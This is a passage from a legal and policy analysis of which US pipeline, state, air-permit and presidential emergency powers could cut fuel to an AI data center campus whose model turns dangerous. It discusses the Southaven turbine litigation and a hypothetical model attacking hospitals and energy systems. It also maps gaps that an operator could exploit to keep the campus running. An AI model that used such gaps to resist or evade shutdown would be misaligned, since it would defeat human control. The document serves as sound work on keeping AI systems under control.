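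The rules let PHMSA inspect a pipeline for defects whenever it considers an inspection appropriate, and its inspectors can enter the pipeline company's property at reasonable times. If the lateral contains a type of pipe or equipment that PHMSA has found to be hazardous, the operator has to show that the equipment is safe in that particular line. But many campus laterals are new, and a new gas transmission line has to pass a pressure test before it opens, so PHMSA is unlikely to find a serious defect in the same week as an AI emergency.

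If the campus's generators started and stopped so abruptly that they pushed the pipeline's pressure outside safe limits, PHMSA could restrict how quickly the campus took gas. But the campus could probably comply and keep running, as it could under an operational flow order.

On intrastate pipelines, a state agency usually enforces the safety rules. PHMSA certifies the agency, which must adopt the federal minimum standards and can add stricter ones. In Texas, this agency is the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. State agencies use their own procedures, so their deadlines may differ from PHMSA's, but they too can act only on a safety problem in the pipe. Where no certified state agency exists, PHMSA enforces the rules itself.

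Neither section 60112 nor the emergency order provision is expressly limited to interstate lines. It is less clear whether PHMSA could override a certified state agency that had looked at an intrastate lateral and found it safe. If an intrastate lateral had a real defect, the state agency would be the obvious place to start, because its inspectors would normally know the line best.

### Using a safety order as a pretext

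An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model might be tempted to exaggerate a minor defect, or invent one, to close a sound lateral. This could work briefly, because a corrective action order can take effect immediately and the operator's request for review doesn't automatically suspend it. A pipeline company that wanted to help might not request a review at all.

The campus would then go to court, and a judge could suspend the order within days. Courts can set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or lack a factual basis. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship on the U.S. census because the official reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. A false safety order would be vulnerable for the same reason. PHMSA has to state the facts behind its finding, and under the rules in eCFR the operator can demand the case file. If the file contained no evidence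 that the pipe was dangerous, the government would struggle to defend the order.

A real defect would make PHMSA's order much easier to defend in court, even if officials were also glad that the computers stopped. In the census case, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons for a decision as long as its stated reason is genuine. Judges would probably compare the order with PHMSA's treatment of similar defects elsewhere. If PHMSA had closed this lateral for a flaw that normally leads to a small pressure cut, or kept it closed after the repair, the safety explanation would look much less believable.

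Using a safety order as a pretext could also make pipelines less safe. PHMSA has relatively few inspectors and depends on companies to find and report many of their own problems. Companies would have a reason to report less if they thought the government might use a minor defect to shut down a customer it disliked. And if a court struck down the order, the campus would get its gas back and its lawyers would have evidence of bad faith against the next attempt.

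## What state regulators and governors can order

A campus in Texas can get all its gas through pipelines that never leave the state and are regulated mainly by the state. States also usually decide whether a gas-fired power plant gets an air permit, a power that FERC and PHMSA lack.

| State | Gas regulator | Order of cuts in a shortage | Air permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Railroad Commission | Statewide rule | Commission on Environmental Quality |
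| Mississippi | Public Service Commission | Mainly utility tariffs | Environmental Quality Permit Board |
| Tennessee | Public Utility Commission, or the city for a city-owned utility | Mainly utility tariffs | Shelby County Health Department, in Memphis |
| New Mexico | Public Regulation Commission | Mainly utility tariffs | Environment Department |

Of the four states, only Texas appears to have a detailed statewide ranking of whose gas a utility cuts first. New Mexico's gas regulator will have little say over Project Jupiter because the campus plans to take its gas from an interstate pipeline.

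### Where a data center ranks in a Texas gas shortage

The Railroad Commission of Texas had ranked gas customers under Order 489 since January 1973. The order put homes, hospitals and schools first and interruptible customers last, and it had no tier for power plants, as UT Law CLE's *Resiliency/Curtailment Priorities between Gas Utilities and Electric Utilities* shows. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri cut gas supplies in Texas just as demand for heat and electricity rose. The commission held an emergency meeting and moved power plants that serve homes and other essential users up to second place, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas Railroad Commission issues emergency order*. The commission says this helped 99.95% of local gas utilities' residential customers keep their service during the storm.

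A permanent rule replaced Order 489 in September 2022. Railroad Commission of Texas' *Curtailment Plan* sets out seven tiers of firm customers, and a gas utility that runs short cuts from the bottom:

1. Homes, hospitals, water plants, emergency services and other "human needs" customers, and the local networks that supply them.
2. Electric generation facilities.
3. The minimum gas that factories and businesses need to prevent physical harm or keep people safe, if no other fuel would do.
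4. Small industrial and ordinary commercial customers that use less than 3 million cubic feet a day.
5. Large industrial and commercial customers that can't use another fuel.
6. Large industrial and commercial customers that can.
7. Everyone else.

A plant that serves only a data center probably doesn't belong in the second tier, even though it generates electricity. While the commission was drafting the rule, gas utilities and public power companies asked it to leave out plants that only make electricity for a customer's own use. The commission agreed and limited the tier to facilities registered with ERCOT or another grid operator (Cochran 2022, *Adoption of Amendments to §7.455 and Repeal of §7.305*).

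That leaves the industrial and commercial tiers. Three million cubic feet a day can fuel only about 13 MW of simple-cycle turbines, so a large campus is far too big for the fourth tier. A campus that can burn only gas would rank fifth, and one with dual-fuel turbines would rank sixth, so the utility would cut off the dual-fuel campus first, even though it could switch to diesel and keep computing.

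A campus could try to move up to the second tier by registering its plant with ERCOT. The definition of an electric generation facility includes co-generation and backup power systems, and it sets no minimum for how much of the electricity must reach the grid. The rule also lets a gas utility rely on what customers tell it about how they use the gas. A campus with a grid connection and registered generators would have a reasonable claim to that tier.

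The rule is less useful when gas is plentiful, because it applies only if a utility finds that it may be unable to serve its firm customers. Two oil and gas groups wanted to limit curtailment to identifiable disruptions, and power companies wanted to stop gas utilities from deciding alone that a curtailment was necessary. The commission refused both requests because it thought the utility was in the best position to judge, according to Cochran's memo. A utility willing to cooperate would therefore have some discretion. But it would have to cut the sixth and seventh tiers before a gas-only campus in the fifth, and then spread any fifth-tier cut among all the customers in that tier on the affected part of its system.

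What the commission can order also depends on who owns the gas. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1975 that the commission can't dispose of another party's gas just because it is traveling through a utility's pipe. If the campus buys its gas from an independent seller, the utility can cut transportation when it lacks capacity, but the rule doesn't let it redirect the campus's gas to homes.

A utility can also write its own curtailment plan and put AI data centers last, as long as the plan's first three tiers match the commission's. Commission staff can approve a plan if nobody requests a hearing within 30 days, but a campus would almost certainly request one. The commission can act faster, since it changed the ranking in a single meeting in 2021. It could rank data centers last the same way before the next freeze, and they would lose their gas early in a shortage and get it back when the weather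 warmed.

### The governors' emergency powers

The governor of Texas has broader powers than the Railroad Commission. The Texas Disaster Act lets the governor declare a disaster over an imminent threat of widespread or severe harm, and it lists a "cybersecurity event" among the possible causes. After a declaration, the governor can suspend or limit the sale and transportation of combustibles, and can commandeer private property if the state pays compensation. The governor's orders have the force of law. A declaration lasts 30 days, and the governor can renew it.

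These powers fit an AI emergency better than anything in the Natural Gas Act or the pipeline safety law. If a model were breaking into hospital computers across Texas, the governor could call that a cybersecurity event, declare a disaster and order an intrastate pipeline company to stop carrying gas to the campus. The order would rest on a provision covering combustibles, which include natural gas. But no governor appears to have used this provision to close a pipeline to one customer. Because the provision also covers alcohol and explosives, a court might decide that legislators meant only goods that make a riot worse, such as cans of gasoline.

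The Disaster Act also covers an "energy emergency", but that means a fuel shortage. It wouldn't apply to a campus with plenty of gas.

Tennessee's emergency management law covers technological and man-made emergencies and explicitly lets the governor limit or suspend utility services, including gas mains and electricity distribution, in the public interest. A governor could use it to stop both the gas and the grid power to a campus in Memphis. Mississippi's law also covers man-made and technological emergencies and lets the governor commandeer private property, so the governor could perhaps take control of a lateral and close it. New Mexico's All Hazard Emergency Management Act gives the governor general direction of the state's response, but using it to cut off a single gas customer would require a broader reading of the law.

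All four governors would have trouble cutting off gas from an interstate pipeline, because federal law leaves states little room to interfere with its service. They may also not want to stop a campus. In June 2026, Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, backed xAI in a lawsuit over its turbines, citing "vital state and national interests", according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

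Texas has been willing to slow data centers, but only through the electric grid. In August 2026, the governor's pause on grid approvals for data centers was in force. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF analysts thought the pause could delay a fifth of planned US data center capacity. The pause exempted sites that power themselves, so it gives developers another reason to build their own gas plants and does not affect a self-powered campus that is already running.

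### Memphis's city-owned utility

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) belongs to the city. The mayor appoints its board with the city council's approval, and the council approves its rates. Tennessee's Public Utility Commission sets rates and service terms for private gas companies but not for city-owned ones. If a campus takes its gas from MLGW, the city could cut off that supply without asking the state commission or FERC. MLGW also delivers the city's electricity, so the same officials could cut off the campus's power.

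Because the city owns MLGW, the utility faces a constitutional limit that a private gas company wouldn't. In a 1978 case, MLGW had repeatedly disconnected a couple during a dispute over two sets of utility bills for one house. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Tennessee law gave customers a right to continued service unless the utility had good cause to end it. As part of the government, MLGW therefore had to give customers notice and a chance to object before cutting them off.

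A campus operator would claim the same right. But when delay would endanger the public, courts let a government act first and hold the hearing afterward, as they have with spoiled food and unsafe mines. An attack on hospitals would probably justify acting first. In a long-running dispute over permits, MLGW would have to hear the operator's objections before it closed the valve.

MLGW also could not stop every turbine that powers xAI's computers in Memphis. The data halls of Colossus 2, xAI's second campus in the area, are in Memphis, but most of its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi officials therefore have authority over the power plant, even though the computers are under Tennessee's jurisdiction.

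### How an air permit can stop a gas plant

If a plant runs without a required air permit or violates its permit, a regulator or court can order the operator to stop the turbines even though gas is still available. The order can also cover diesel generators, which makes it harder for the operator to switch fuels. But it works only if the operator turns off its own machines, while a gas company can close a valve without the operator's help.

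Under the Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution needs a permit before construction begins. For simple-cycle gas turbines, the usual threshold is 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Most states issue the permits themselves, under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. An approved plan is enforceable as federal law, so EPA can sue over a missing permit even if the state is satisfied. Citizens can also sue, after 60 days' notice.

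### Mississippi's exemption for the Southaven turbines

In July 2025 xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it wanted to power Colossus 2 with portable gas turbines until it had a permit for a permanent plant. MDEQ agreed on July 29 that the turbines needed no air permit, and the first three arrived three days later. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), MDEQ called them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

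Many more followed. Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists the arrival date and capacity of each one, which makes it possible to work out how the plant grew:

| Date | Turbines on site | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 405 |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 |
| April 14, 2026 | 37 | 876 |
| May 9, 2026 | 58 | 1,461 |
| June 10, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 |
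| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 |

These are the manufacturers' ratings. Under local conditions xAI expected about 1,700 MW from all 69.

News reports and a lawsuit gave lower numbers because they relied on older information. The civil rights group NAACP sued on April 14 over "at least" 27 turbines, the January count, when there were already 37. On July 14 Reuters reported 59 turbines without federal air permits, citing emails between MDEQ and xAI's consultant. Of those, 57 were in Southaven and two were at another site Reuters couldn't locate. The state's list shows 58 in Southaven by May 9 and 67 on July 14, so the emails were probably several weeks old. Reuters's Southaven count is still one lower than the state's May 9 count.

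The 41 turbines in xAI's state permit are separate from the temporary ones. They make up the permanent plant, of about 1.2 GW, that will replace the temporary one. Mississippi's Permit Board approved it on March 11, 2026, three weeks after the only public hearing. The process took about seven months.

### The lawsuit and the removal agreement

The NAACP argues that MDEQ had no power to exempt turbines that the Clean Air Act covers. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued. Its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the turbines aren't mobile and that it doesn't matter whether they are temporary. EPA had similarly stated in January that temporary turbines need permits if their emissions exceed the thresholds. It later told Reuters that it was considering more flexible rules for portable units.

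In June, the U.S. Justice Department asked to join the case against xAI and have it dismissed, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. A Pentagon official declared that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, according to Gaffney's *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* (2026).

On July 30, with the lawsuit pending, MDEQ and an xAI subsidiary signed an agreement that the press described as a plan to remove all 69 turbines. It set a retirement date for each turbine, but many of the dates were far off:

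- Eleven turbines had to stop by late August 2026, 12 months after they arrived.
- Two more have to stop by December 17, 2026, and another 14 by December 31. Thirteen of those 14 may run longer than 12 months because the permanent turbines are late, and three of them will have had 17 months.
- The other 42 can run until dates between March and July 2027. They have a combined capacity of 1,200 MW, so the state would still allow a very large temporary plant on New Year's Day.

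The agreement also states that xAI hasn't violated Mississippi's air permitting rules. In return, xAI can't add more temporary turbines, and it must keep its pollution controls running and report to MDEQ every two weeks. If xAI breaks these terms for a particular turbine, that turbine immediately loses its exemption. MDEQ could then take action, but wouldn't have to. Environmental groups objected that the agreement allowed another year of illegal pollution, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

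The agreement between the state and the company didn't bind the federal judge, Debra Brown. On October 19 she let the Justice Department join the case but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state governments choose not to enforce the act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

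On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable, but her ruling rejects the legal basis for running the turbines without permits.

### Fifteen months of turbines

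By the time of that ruling, xAI had had turbines in Southaven for 15 months, though they weren't all running the whole time. Thermal images in the NAACP's notice show at least nine of the first 18 operating on October 31, 2025. The NAACP had sued more than six months before the ruling, and Brown still hadn't decided its request for an injunction, which was nearly six months old. In the three months after the lawsuit began, xAI added 32 turbines and doubled the plant's capacity.

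The threat of fines didn't stop it either. The Clean Air Act allows a penalty of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $8.6 million a day. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, 1,700 MW of computing would bring in about $54 million a day.

An injunction would be more serious, but the national security argument could matter again when Judge Brown considers one. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she found the argument irrelevant to the Justice Department's request for dismissal. But a judge must weigh the public interest before granting a preliminary injunction, and in 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on Navy sonar training largely because of military needs.

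If xAI defied an injunction, Brown could hold the company in contempt and might also be able to order its gas supplier to stop deliveries. Federal injunctions bind outsiders who knowingly help a party break them. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a judge require a telephone company to assist an investigation even though the company had done nothing wrong. An order to the gas supplier would be a slow way to cut off a campus's gas, but it wouldn't require a gas shortage or a defective pipe.

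The opportunity may not last. In November 2026, the Permit Board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Once those turbines replace the temporary ones, opponents will have to overturn the permit in court or show that xAI is violating it. The campus has also gained another source of electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, has connected Colossus 2 to its grid, and Elon Musk says the connection will provide almost a gigawatt (Skidmore, DataCenter Dynamics). TVA hasn't confirmed that figure.

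At Colossus 1, in Memphis, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. By the end of summer 2025, the campus also had grid power from TVA. Opposition may have hastened the removals, but the grid connection let xAI give up turbines without turning off its computers.

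### Emergency orders under the Clean Air Act

EPA has a much faster power under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7603. If it has evidence that a pollution source presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment, it can ask a federal court to stop the emissions immediately. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, EPA can issue the order itself. It first has to consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if EPA goes to court within that time.

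Section 303 applies despite anything else in the act, and it expressly includes moving sources. An operator therefore couldn't defeat an order by arguing that it had a valid permit or that its turbines were mounted on trailers. The order could also cover every engine and turbine on the site, regardless of fuel.

EPA showed how fast this can be in November 1971, when stagnant air trapped heavy smoke over Birmingham, Alabama. In the middle of the night, a federal judge ordered 23 companies to stop or reduce their operations, and the order stayed in force until the weather changed about a day later. In May 2021, EPA issued its own order against the Limetree Bay refinery in the U.S. Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with oil. The refinery had already stopped operating two days earlier, so the case is weaker evidence of speed.

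Long-term pollution is harder to treat as an emergency. In February 2023 the Justice Department used section 303 to sue Denka, a chemical company in Louisiana, over emissions that EPA linked to a higher cancer risk. It dropped the case two years later, before a court had decided whether the danger was imminent. Southaven's pollution looks more like Denka's than Birmingham's. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and Reuters found that asthma rates were already above the county averages in 27 of 28 nearby census tracts. These figures are reasons to worry about years of exposure, but to justify an overnight shutdown EPA would have to show an immediate danger, such as a severe smog episode to which the turbines were contributing.

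Only EPA can use the emergency authority in section 303 of the Clean Air Act, so the NAACP can't invoke it. EPA is unlikely to use it because the Justice Department is defending xAI's turbines in court. The Act also requires each state's plan to include comparable authority, so Mississippi could act without EPA, but its regulators maintain that the turbines comply with state rules.

If the danger came from an AI model, EPA would face the same difficulty as PHMSA, because a judge would be unlikely to accept a cyberattack as air pollution. EPA could act only if the emissions themselves were dangerous. It would have less evidence of that at Project Jupiter, because fuel cells emit very little of the smog-forming pollution that turbines and engines produce.

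## Presidential emergency powers over natural gas

FERC can act only on a problem with gas service, PHMSA on a problem with a pipe, and the air regulators on pollution. The President has wider emergency powers over fuel. President Jimmy Carter signed three of them into law on November 9, 1978, after years of gas shortages. They let the President move gas from one user to another or forbid power plants to burn it. But all three require a fuel shortage, and a campus running a dangerous model would probably have plenty of fuel.

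| Law | Shortage required | What the President can order | Time limit | Who can sign the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Gas Policy Act, 15 U.S.C. 3361–3364 | Severe gas shortage that endangers high-priority uses | Emergency purchases and the transfer of gas between users | 120 days, renewable | Secretary of Energy, once the President has declared an emergency |
| 15 U.S.C. 717z | The same | Plants that can burn oil must stop burning gas | 120 days, renewable | Secretary of Energy, once the President has declared an emergency |
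| 42 U.S.C. 8374(b) | National energy shortage with one of several listed causes | Plants must stop using gas, petroleum or both as their primary energy source | 90 days, with congressional review of any extension | Only the President |

### The winter of 1977

The 1978 laws grew out of the winter of 1976–77, when extreme cold left pipelines in the eastern United States short of gas, and many factories and schools closed. The Senate began debating an emergency bill on January 26, 1977. Carter signed it on February 2 and declared an emergency the same day.

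The *Emergency Natural Gas Act of 1977* let the President order an interstate pipeline to deliver gas to another pipeline or a local distribution company for high-priority use. Congress defined high-priority use as use in homes, in commercial establishments that burn less than 50,000 cubic feet on their peak day, or wherever a cut would endanger life, health or physical property. The first two 1978 laws use almost the same definition. Since 50,000 cubic feet a day can run only about 220 kW of simple-cycle turbines, no AI campus would qualify as a small commercial user.

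Carter put Federal Power Commission chairman Richard Dunham in charge, and Dunham ordered pipelines to send gas from the West to the East. Violators faced a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and compliance was a defense against claims for breach of contract. Only one court could hear challenges to the orders, and no court could suspend an order before reaching a final judgment.

The 1977 emergency is good evidence that the federal government can redirect gas within days, but poor evidence that it could cut off a particular customer, because the orders were meant to keep homes warm and the law expired within months. The most useful precedent for an AI emergency may be how quickly Congress acted. The bill was signed into law a week after Senate debate began, and Congress could presumably pass a law for dangerous AI campuses as fast if its leaders agreed. Even a week would be too long if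 a campus's model were already attacking other systems.

### Allocating gas under the Natural Gas Policy Act

To use the emergency powers in the Natural Gas Policy Act, the President must find that a severe gas shortage exists or is imminent, nationally or in one region, and that it endangers high-priority uses. The President must also find that the powers are reasonably necessary and that the government has tried the alternatives as far as practicable. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the President can renew it while the shortage continues.

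The government has to try emergency purchases before it can allocate gas, which means ordering one company to give it up so that another can supply high-priority users. It can authorize interstate pipelines and the local distribution companies they serve to buy gas on contracts of up to four months, and it can order other pipelines to carry the gas. If those purchases are unlikely to meet the need, the President can order an allocation.

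Under the U.S. Code, a pipeline or local distribution company can't receive allocated gas until it has ordered an end to all its deliveries for other uses and has tried as far as practicable to stop them. A campus on that company's system would lose its gas, along with the factories and large businesses. Power plants would lose theirs too, unless the President found that cutting them off would endanger life, health or property. Using this power to stop one campus could shut down industry across a region and might cause blackouts.

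The cut might also not affect the campus, because it applies only to companies that receive the extra gas. A campus in Texas on an intrastate pipeline, for example, could keep running during a gas emergency in New England.

The President can take the gas from three sources, in a fixed order. The first is gas saved by forbidding power plants to burn it under section 717z. If that isn't enough, the President can take gas from interstate pipelines, but only after a governor has reported that the state's own powers can't protect high-priority users. The last source is gas that belongs to the company that would have burned it.

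The third source is where the act comes closest to giving the President power over a single customer. If a campus buys its own gas and pays an interstate pipeline to carry it, the President might be able to send that gas to homes instead. But the campus would be entitled to full compensation and could ask for replacement gas rather than money. Before receiving the gas, pipelines and utilities would still have to cut off their own lower-priority customers.

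In 1980, President Carter delegated most of these powers to the Secretary of Energy but kept the power to declare, extend and end an emergency. The Secretary must consult the heads of the EPA and FEMA, among others. Legal challenges to allocation orders go to the Federal Circuit, an appeals court better known for patent cases.

### Broken contracts and state gas rules

An allocation order gives a pipeline company legal protection that it wouldn't have if it cut off a campus as a favor to an official. If a customer sues for breach of contract, the U.S. Code lets the company argue in its defense that it acted to comply with the order. This defense applies in both federal and state cases.

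The defense may not cover every cutoff, however. A pipeline company that cuts off a campus to qualify for allocated gas has to do so before the President issues the allocation order, so the campus could argue that the company wasn't complying with any order at the time. Government lawyers could reduce that risk by writing the allocation order to require the company to keep the campus cut off, though this would protect the company only from that point on. The defense also doesn't cover purchases under the act or the two bans on burning gas.

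Orders under the Natural Gas Policy Act override conflicting state or local programs for allocating or transporting gas. In Texas, a federal order would take precedence over the Railroad Commission's seven-tier ranking of customers. This would help the government cut the campus's supply if the campus had registered its generators with ERCOT and claimed a place in the second tier.

The campus could ask the President to treat its gas as high-priority. It would have to show that losing the gas would endanger life, health or physical property, perhaps because hospitals relied on its computers. The Justice Department's argument that xAI's turbines matter for national security wouldn't be enough on its own, because national security isn't one of those grounds.

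### Making a power plant switch to oil

Section 717z looks better suited to stopping one campus, because the President can apply it to an individual plant. It requires the same kind of gas shortage as the Natural Gas Policy Act does. Once the President declares an emergency, the government can forbid "any electric powerplant or major fuel-burning installation" to burn natural gas.

But the U.S. Code requires three findings about the plant:

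- It has been able to burn petroleum products at some time since September 1, 1977, without damaging its equipment or disrupting its operations.
- A significant amount of the gas it would have burned could reach high-priority users served by an interstate pipeline before the emergency ends.
- Petroleum products will be available to the plant for as long as the order lasts.

An order under section 717z therefore changes the plant's fuel but doesn't shut the plant down. A campus with dual-fuel turbines would switch to diesel, and the President couldn't issue the order if there wasn't enough diesel. The President also couldn't use section 717z against gas-only turbines, spark-ignition engines or fuel cells, because they can't run on petroleum. Propane doesn't count as a petroleum product, so the section wouldn't cover a turbine whose only second fuel is propane.

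The plant could still use gas for ignition, startup, testing and keeping the flame stable. The President must also exempt a plant as far as necessary to relieve an immediate danger to health from air pollution, since burning oil usually pollutes the air more than burning gas.

Congress made these orders hard to block. Before a final judgment, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can suspend one, and it must first give the parties a chance to be heard. In an AI emergency, this would make it harder for the operator to find a sympathetic judge quickly, but the order itself would leave the computers on.

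### Banning gas and oil together

The third power comes from the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act, which Congress passed to move large plants from oil and gas to coal. Congress later repealed much of the act, but the Department of Energy's *Power Plant and Industrial Fuel Use Act* explains that owners of new baseload power plants, which run most of the time, must still certify that the plants could use coal or another alternate fuel.

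*Emergency authorities* (42 U.S.C. § 8374(b)) allows the President to forbid large plants to use natural gas, petroleum or both as their primary energy source. If the order covered both, a campus couldn't lawfully switch its turbines to diesel. It also couldn't use trucked gas, because the ban applies however the fuel is delivered. A campus with a large enough grid connection could still run on utility power.

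The ban, like an air permit order, relies on operators to turn off their machines, because section 8374(b) doesn't authorize the President to close the pipeline. If an operator refused, the government would have to go to court.

To issue the ban, the President must declare a "severe energy supply interruption". The U.S. Code defines this as a national energy supply shortage that meets three tests:

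- It is, or is likely to be, significant in scope and duration and "of an emergency nature".
- It may cause major harm to national safety or the national economy.
- It results, or is likely to result, from an interruption in supplies of imported or domestic petroleum products, or from sabotage, terrorism or an act of God.

The definition doesn't require a shortage of natural gas. An oil embargo could qualify, so the President might be able to stop plants from burning gas even when gas is plentiful.

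An order lasts 90 days or until the interruption ends, whichever comes first. To extend it, the President must send a new order to Congress, and the old one stays in force during the 15-day review period. The President can't delegate the decision, though agencies can write rules to carry it out. The order must appear in the Federal Register, and the President must explain it to Congress within five days of issuing it.

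Section 8374 sets no special rules for court challenges. Judges usually give presidents wide latitude on factual findings that Congress has left to them, as it did here. But the courts would still decide what "national energy supply shortage" means, and a president who declared one when no fuel was in short supply would probably lose.

### Which generators the two bans cover

Section 717z and section 8374(b) both apply to electric powerplants and major fuel-burning installations. Congress defined both terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* long before any data center ran on rented turbines.

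An electric powerplant is a stationary boiler, gas turbine or combined-cycle unit that makes electricity "for purposes of sale or exchange". A major fuel-burning installation is any other stationary boiler, turbine or combined-cycle unit, or an internal combustion engine. Either must be able to burn at least 100 MMBtu an hour, or belong to a group at one site that can burn at least 250 MMBtu an hour. For powerplants, the Energy Department has excluded individual units below 100 MMBtu an hour, even if they belong to such a group.

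A 35 MW simple-cycle turbine using 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour burns about 330 MMBtu an hour, well above the size requirement of 100 MMBtu an hour. At that rate, any such turbine above roughly 10.5 MW would meet the requirement on its own. The turbine is a powerplant if a separate company owns it and sells power to the data center, and an installation if the data center's owner generates the power for its own computers.

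A trailer-mounted turbine is harder to classify. Neither the act nor the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* explains what "stationary" means. The operator could argue that the turbine has wheels so that it can be moved, and that Mississippi's regulators called xAI's turbines mobile. The government could reply that a turbine connected to a gas pipe and heavy cables for a year is stationary. The government has the better argument, and Judge Brown's ruling that the Southaven turbines aren't "mobile sources" should help it, although that ruling concerned a different law.

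Suppose a campus has 210 engines of about 3.3 MW each, for a total of 700 MW. At an efficient 8,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, each engine burns only about 27 MMBtu an hour, but together they burn 5,600 MMBtu an hour, more than 20 times the threshold for a group. The engines are an installation even if their owner sells the power, because the definition of a powerplant doesn't include engines. The department's exclusion for small units doesn't cover them, since it applies only to powerplants.

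The President couldn't use either ban against the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter, because fuel cells aren't boilers, turbines or engines.

| Generators | Owner sells the power | Owner uses the power |
|---|---|---|
| One 35 MW turbine | Powerplant | Installation |
| Trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine | Probably a powerplant | Probably an installation |
| 210 engines totaling 700 MW | Installation | Installation |
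| Fuel cells | Neither | Neither |

Another problem is that section 8374(b) bans gas and petroleum only as a "primary energy source", a term the act now defines only for powerplants. The definition also covered installations until Congress removed them in 1987, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. An operator that uses the power it generates could argue that its turbines no longer have a primary energy source in the legal sense, so the ban does not apply to them.

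A court would probably reject that argument, because Congress left the word "installations" in section 8374(b) and the argument would make it useless there. The judge could give "primary energy source" its ordinary meaning, which is obviously gas for a gas turbine that runs all day. But an operator might gain a few days or weeks while the court considered the argument.

Powerplant operators have a different argument, based on the definition's exception for the minimum fuel needed for startup, testing, flame stabilization and control. To save paperwork, the department automatically treats 25% of a unit's annual fuel as falling within that exception. For a plant that runs steadily all year, that is about 91 days' worth of fuel, slightly more than the 90 days a ban can last.

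It would be absurd if the exception allowed a plant to run normally through the whole emergency. The department wrote the rule for long-term restrictions on fuel use, and a judge might well limit the exception to fuel that a plant actually used for startup and similar purposes. The President could also direct the department to write a narrower rule for the emergency. Still, a government that planned to rely on section 8374(b) should fix the rule in advance.

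### An AI emergency without a fuel shortage

If a model were breaking into hospital computers while gas and oil supplies were normal, the President couldn't declare a gas emergency under either the Natural Gas Policy Act or section 717z. Both require an existing or imminent gas shortage. Section 8374(b) wouldn't apply either, because the attack wouldn't be an energy shortage, even though it might be sabotage and might endanger national safety.

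The President could not satisfy any of the three laws by citing the national energy emergency that Donald Trump declared in January 2025. That executive order called the country's energy production and transportation insufficient, which is neither a finding that homes are about to run out of gas nor a supply interruption caused by sabotage or an oil cutoff. Each law also requires its own declaration.

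These powers become much more relevant if the model attacks the energy system. If it disabled enough pipeline controls to threaten heating in the Northeast, the President could declare a gas emergency while the shortage was still imminent. The President could also declare a severe energy supply interruption if the sabotage caused a national shortage. The definition doesn't explicitly cover imminent shortages, so it is less clear that the President could act before the shortage began.

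A severe winter shortage would also satisfy the two gas laws, whatever the model was doing, and an official might be tempted to use it as an excuse to stop the campus. Unlike an invented pipe defect, the shortage would be real, and moving gas from a data center to homes is what Congress intended. But the power to do so would end with the shortage, even if the model were still dangerous.

### The Defense Production Act

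The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more promising because its main power doesn't require a fuel shortage. The President can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids. A President could argue that a model attacking this infrastructure threatens national defense and that cutting off the campus's gas is an appropriate response. The allocation power expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would first need to check that it was in force.

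In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Presidents Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used the act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas & Electric, a utility that was running out of money. Those orders show that a President can use the act to override a gas company's wishes, but they kept gas flowing to a customer rather than cutting it off.

The Energy Department's rules better support a cutoff. They allow a type of allocation order called a directive, which can require a company to stop producing something or prohibit the use of a material. A directive could require a pipeline company to stop delivering gas to the campus, or require the campus to stop burning it. The act protects anyone who complies from liability for damages, a broader protection than the contract defense in the Natural Gas Policy Act.

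Before using the act to control "the general distribution" of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption. The government could argue that cutting off one campus would not control the general distribution of gas.

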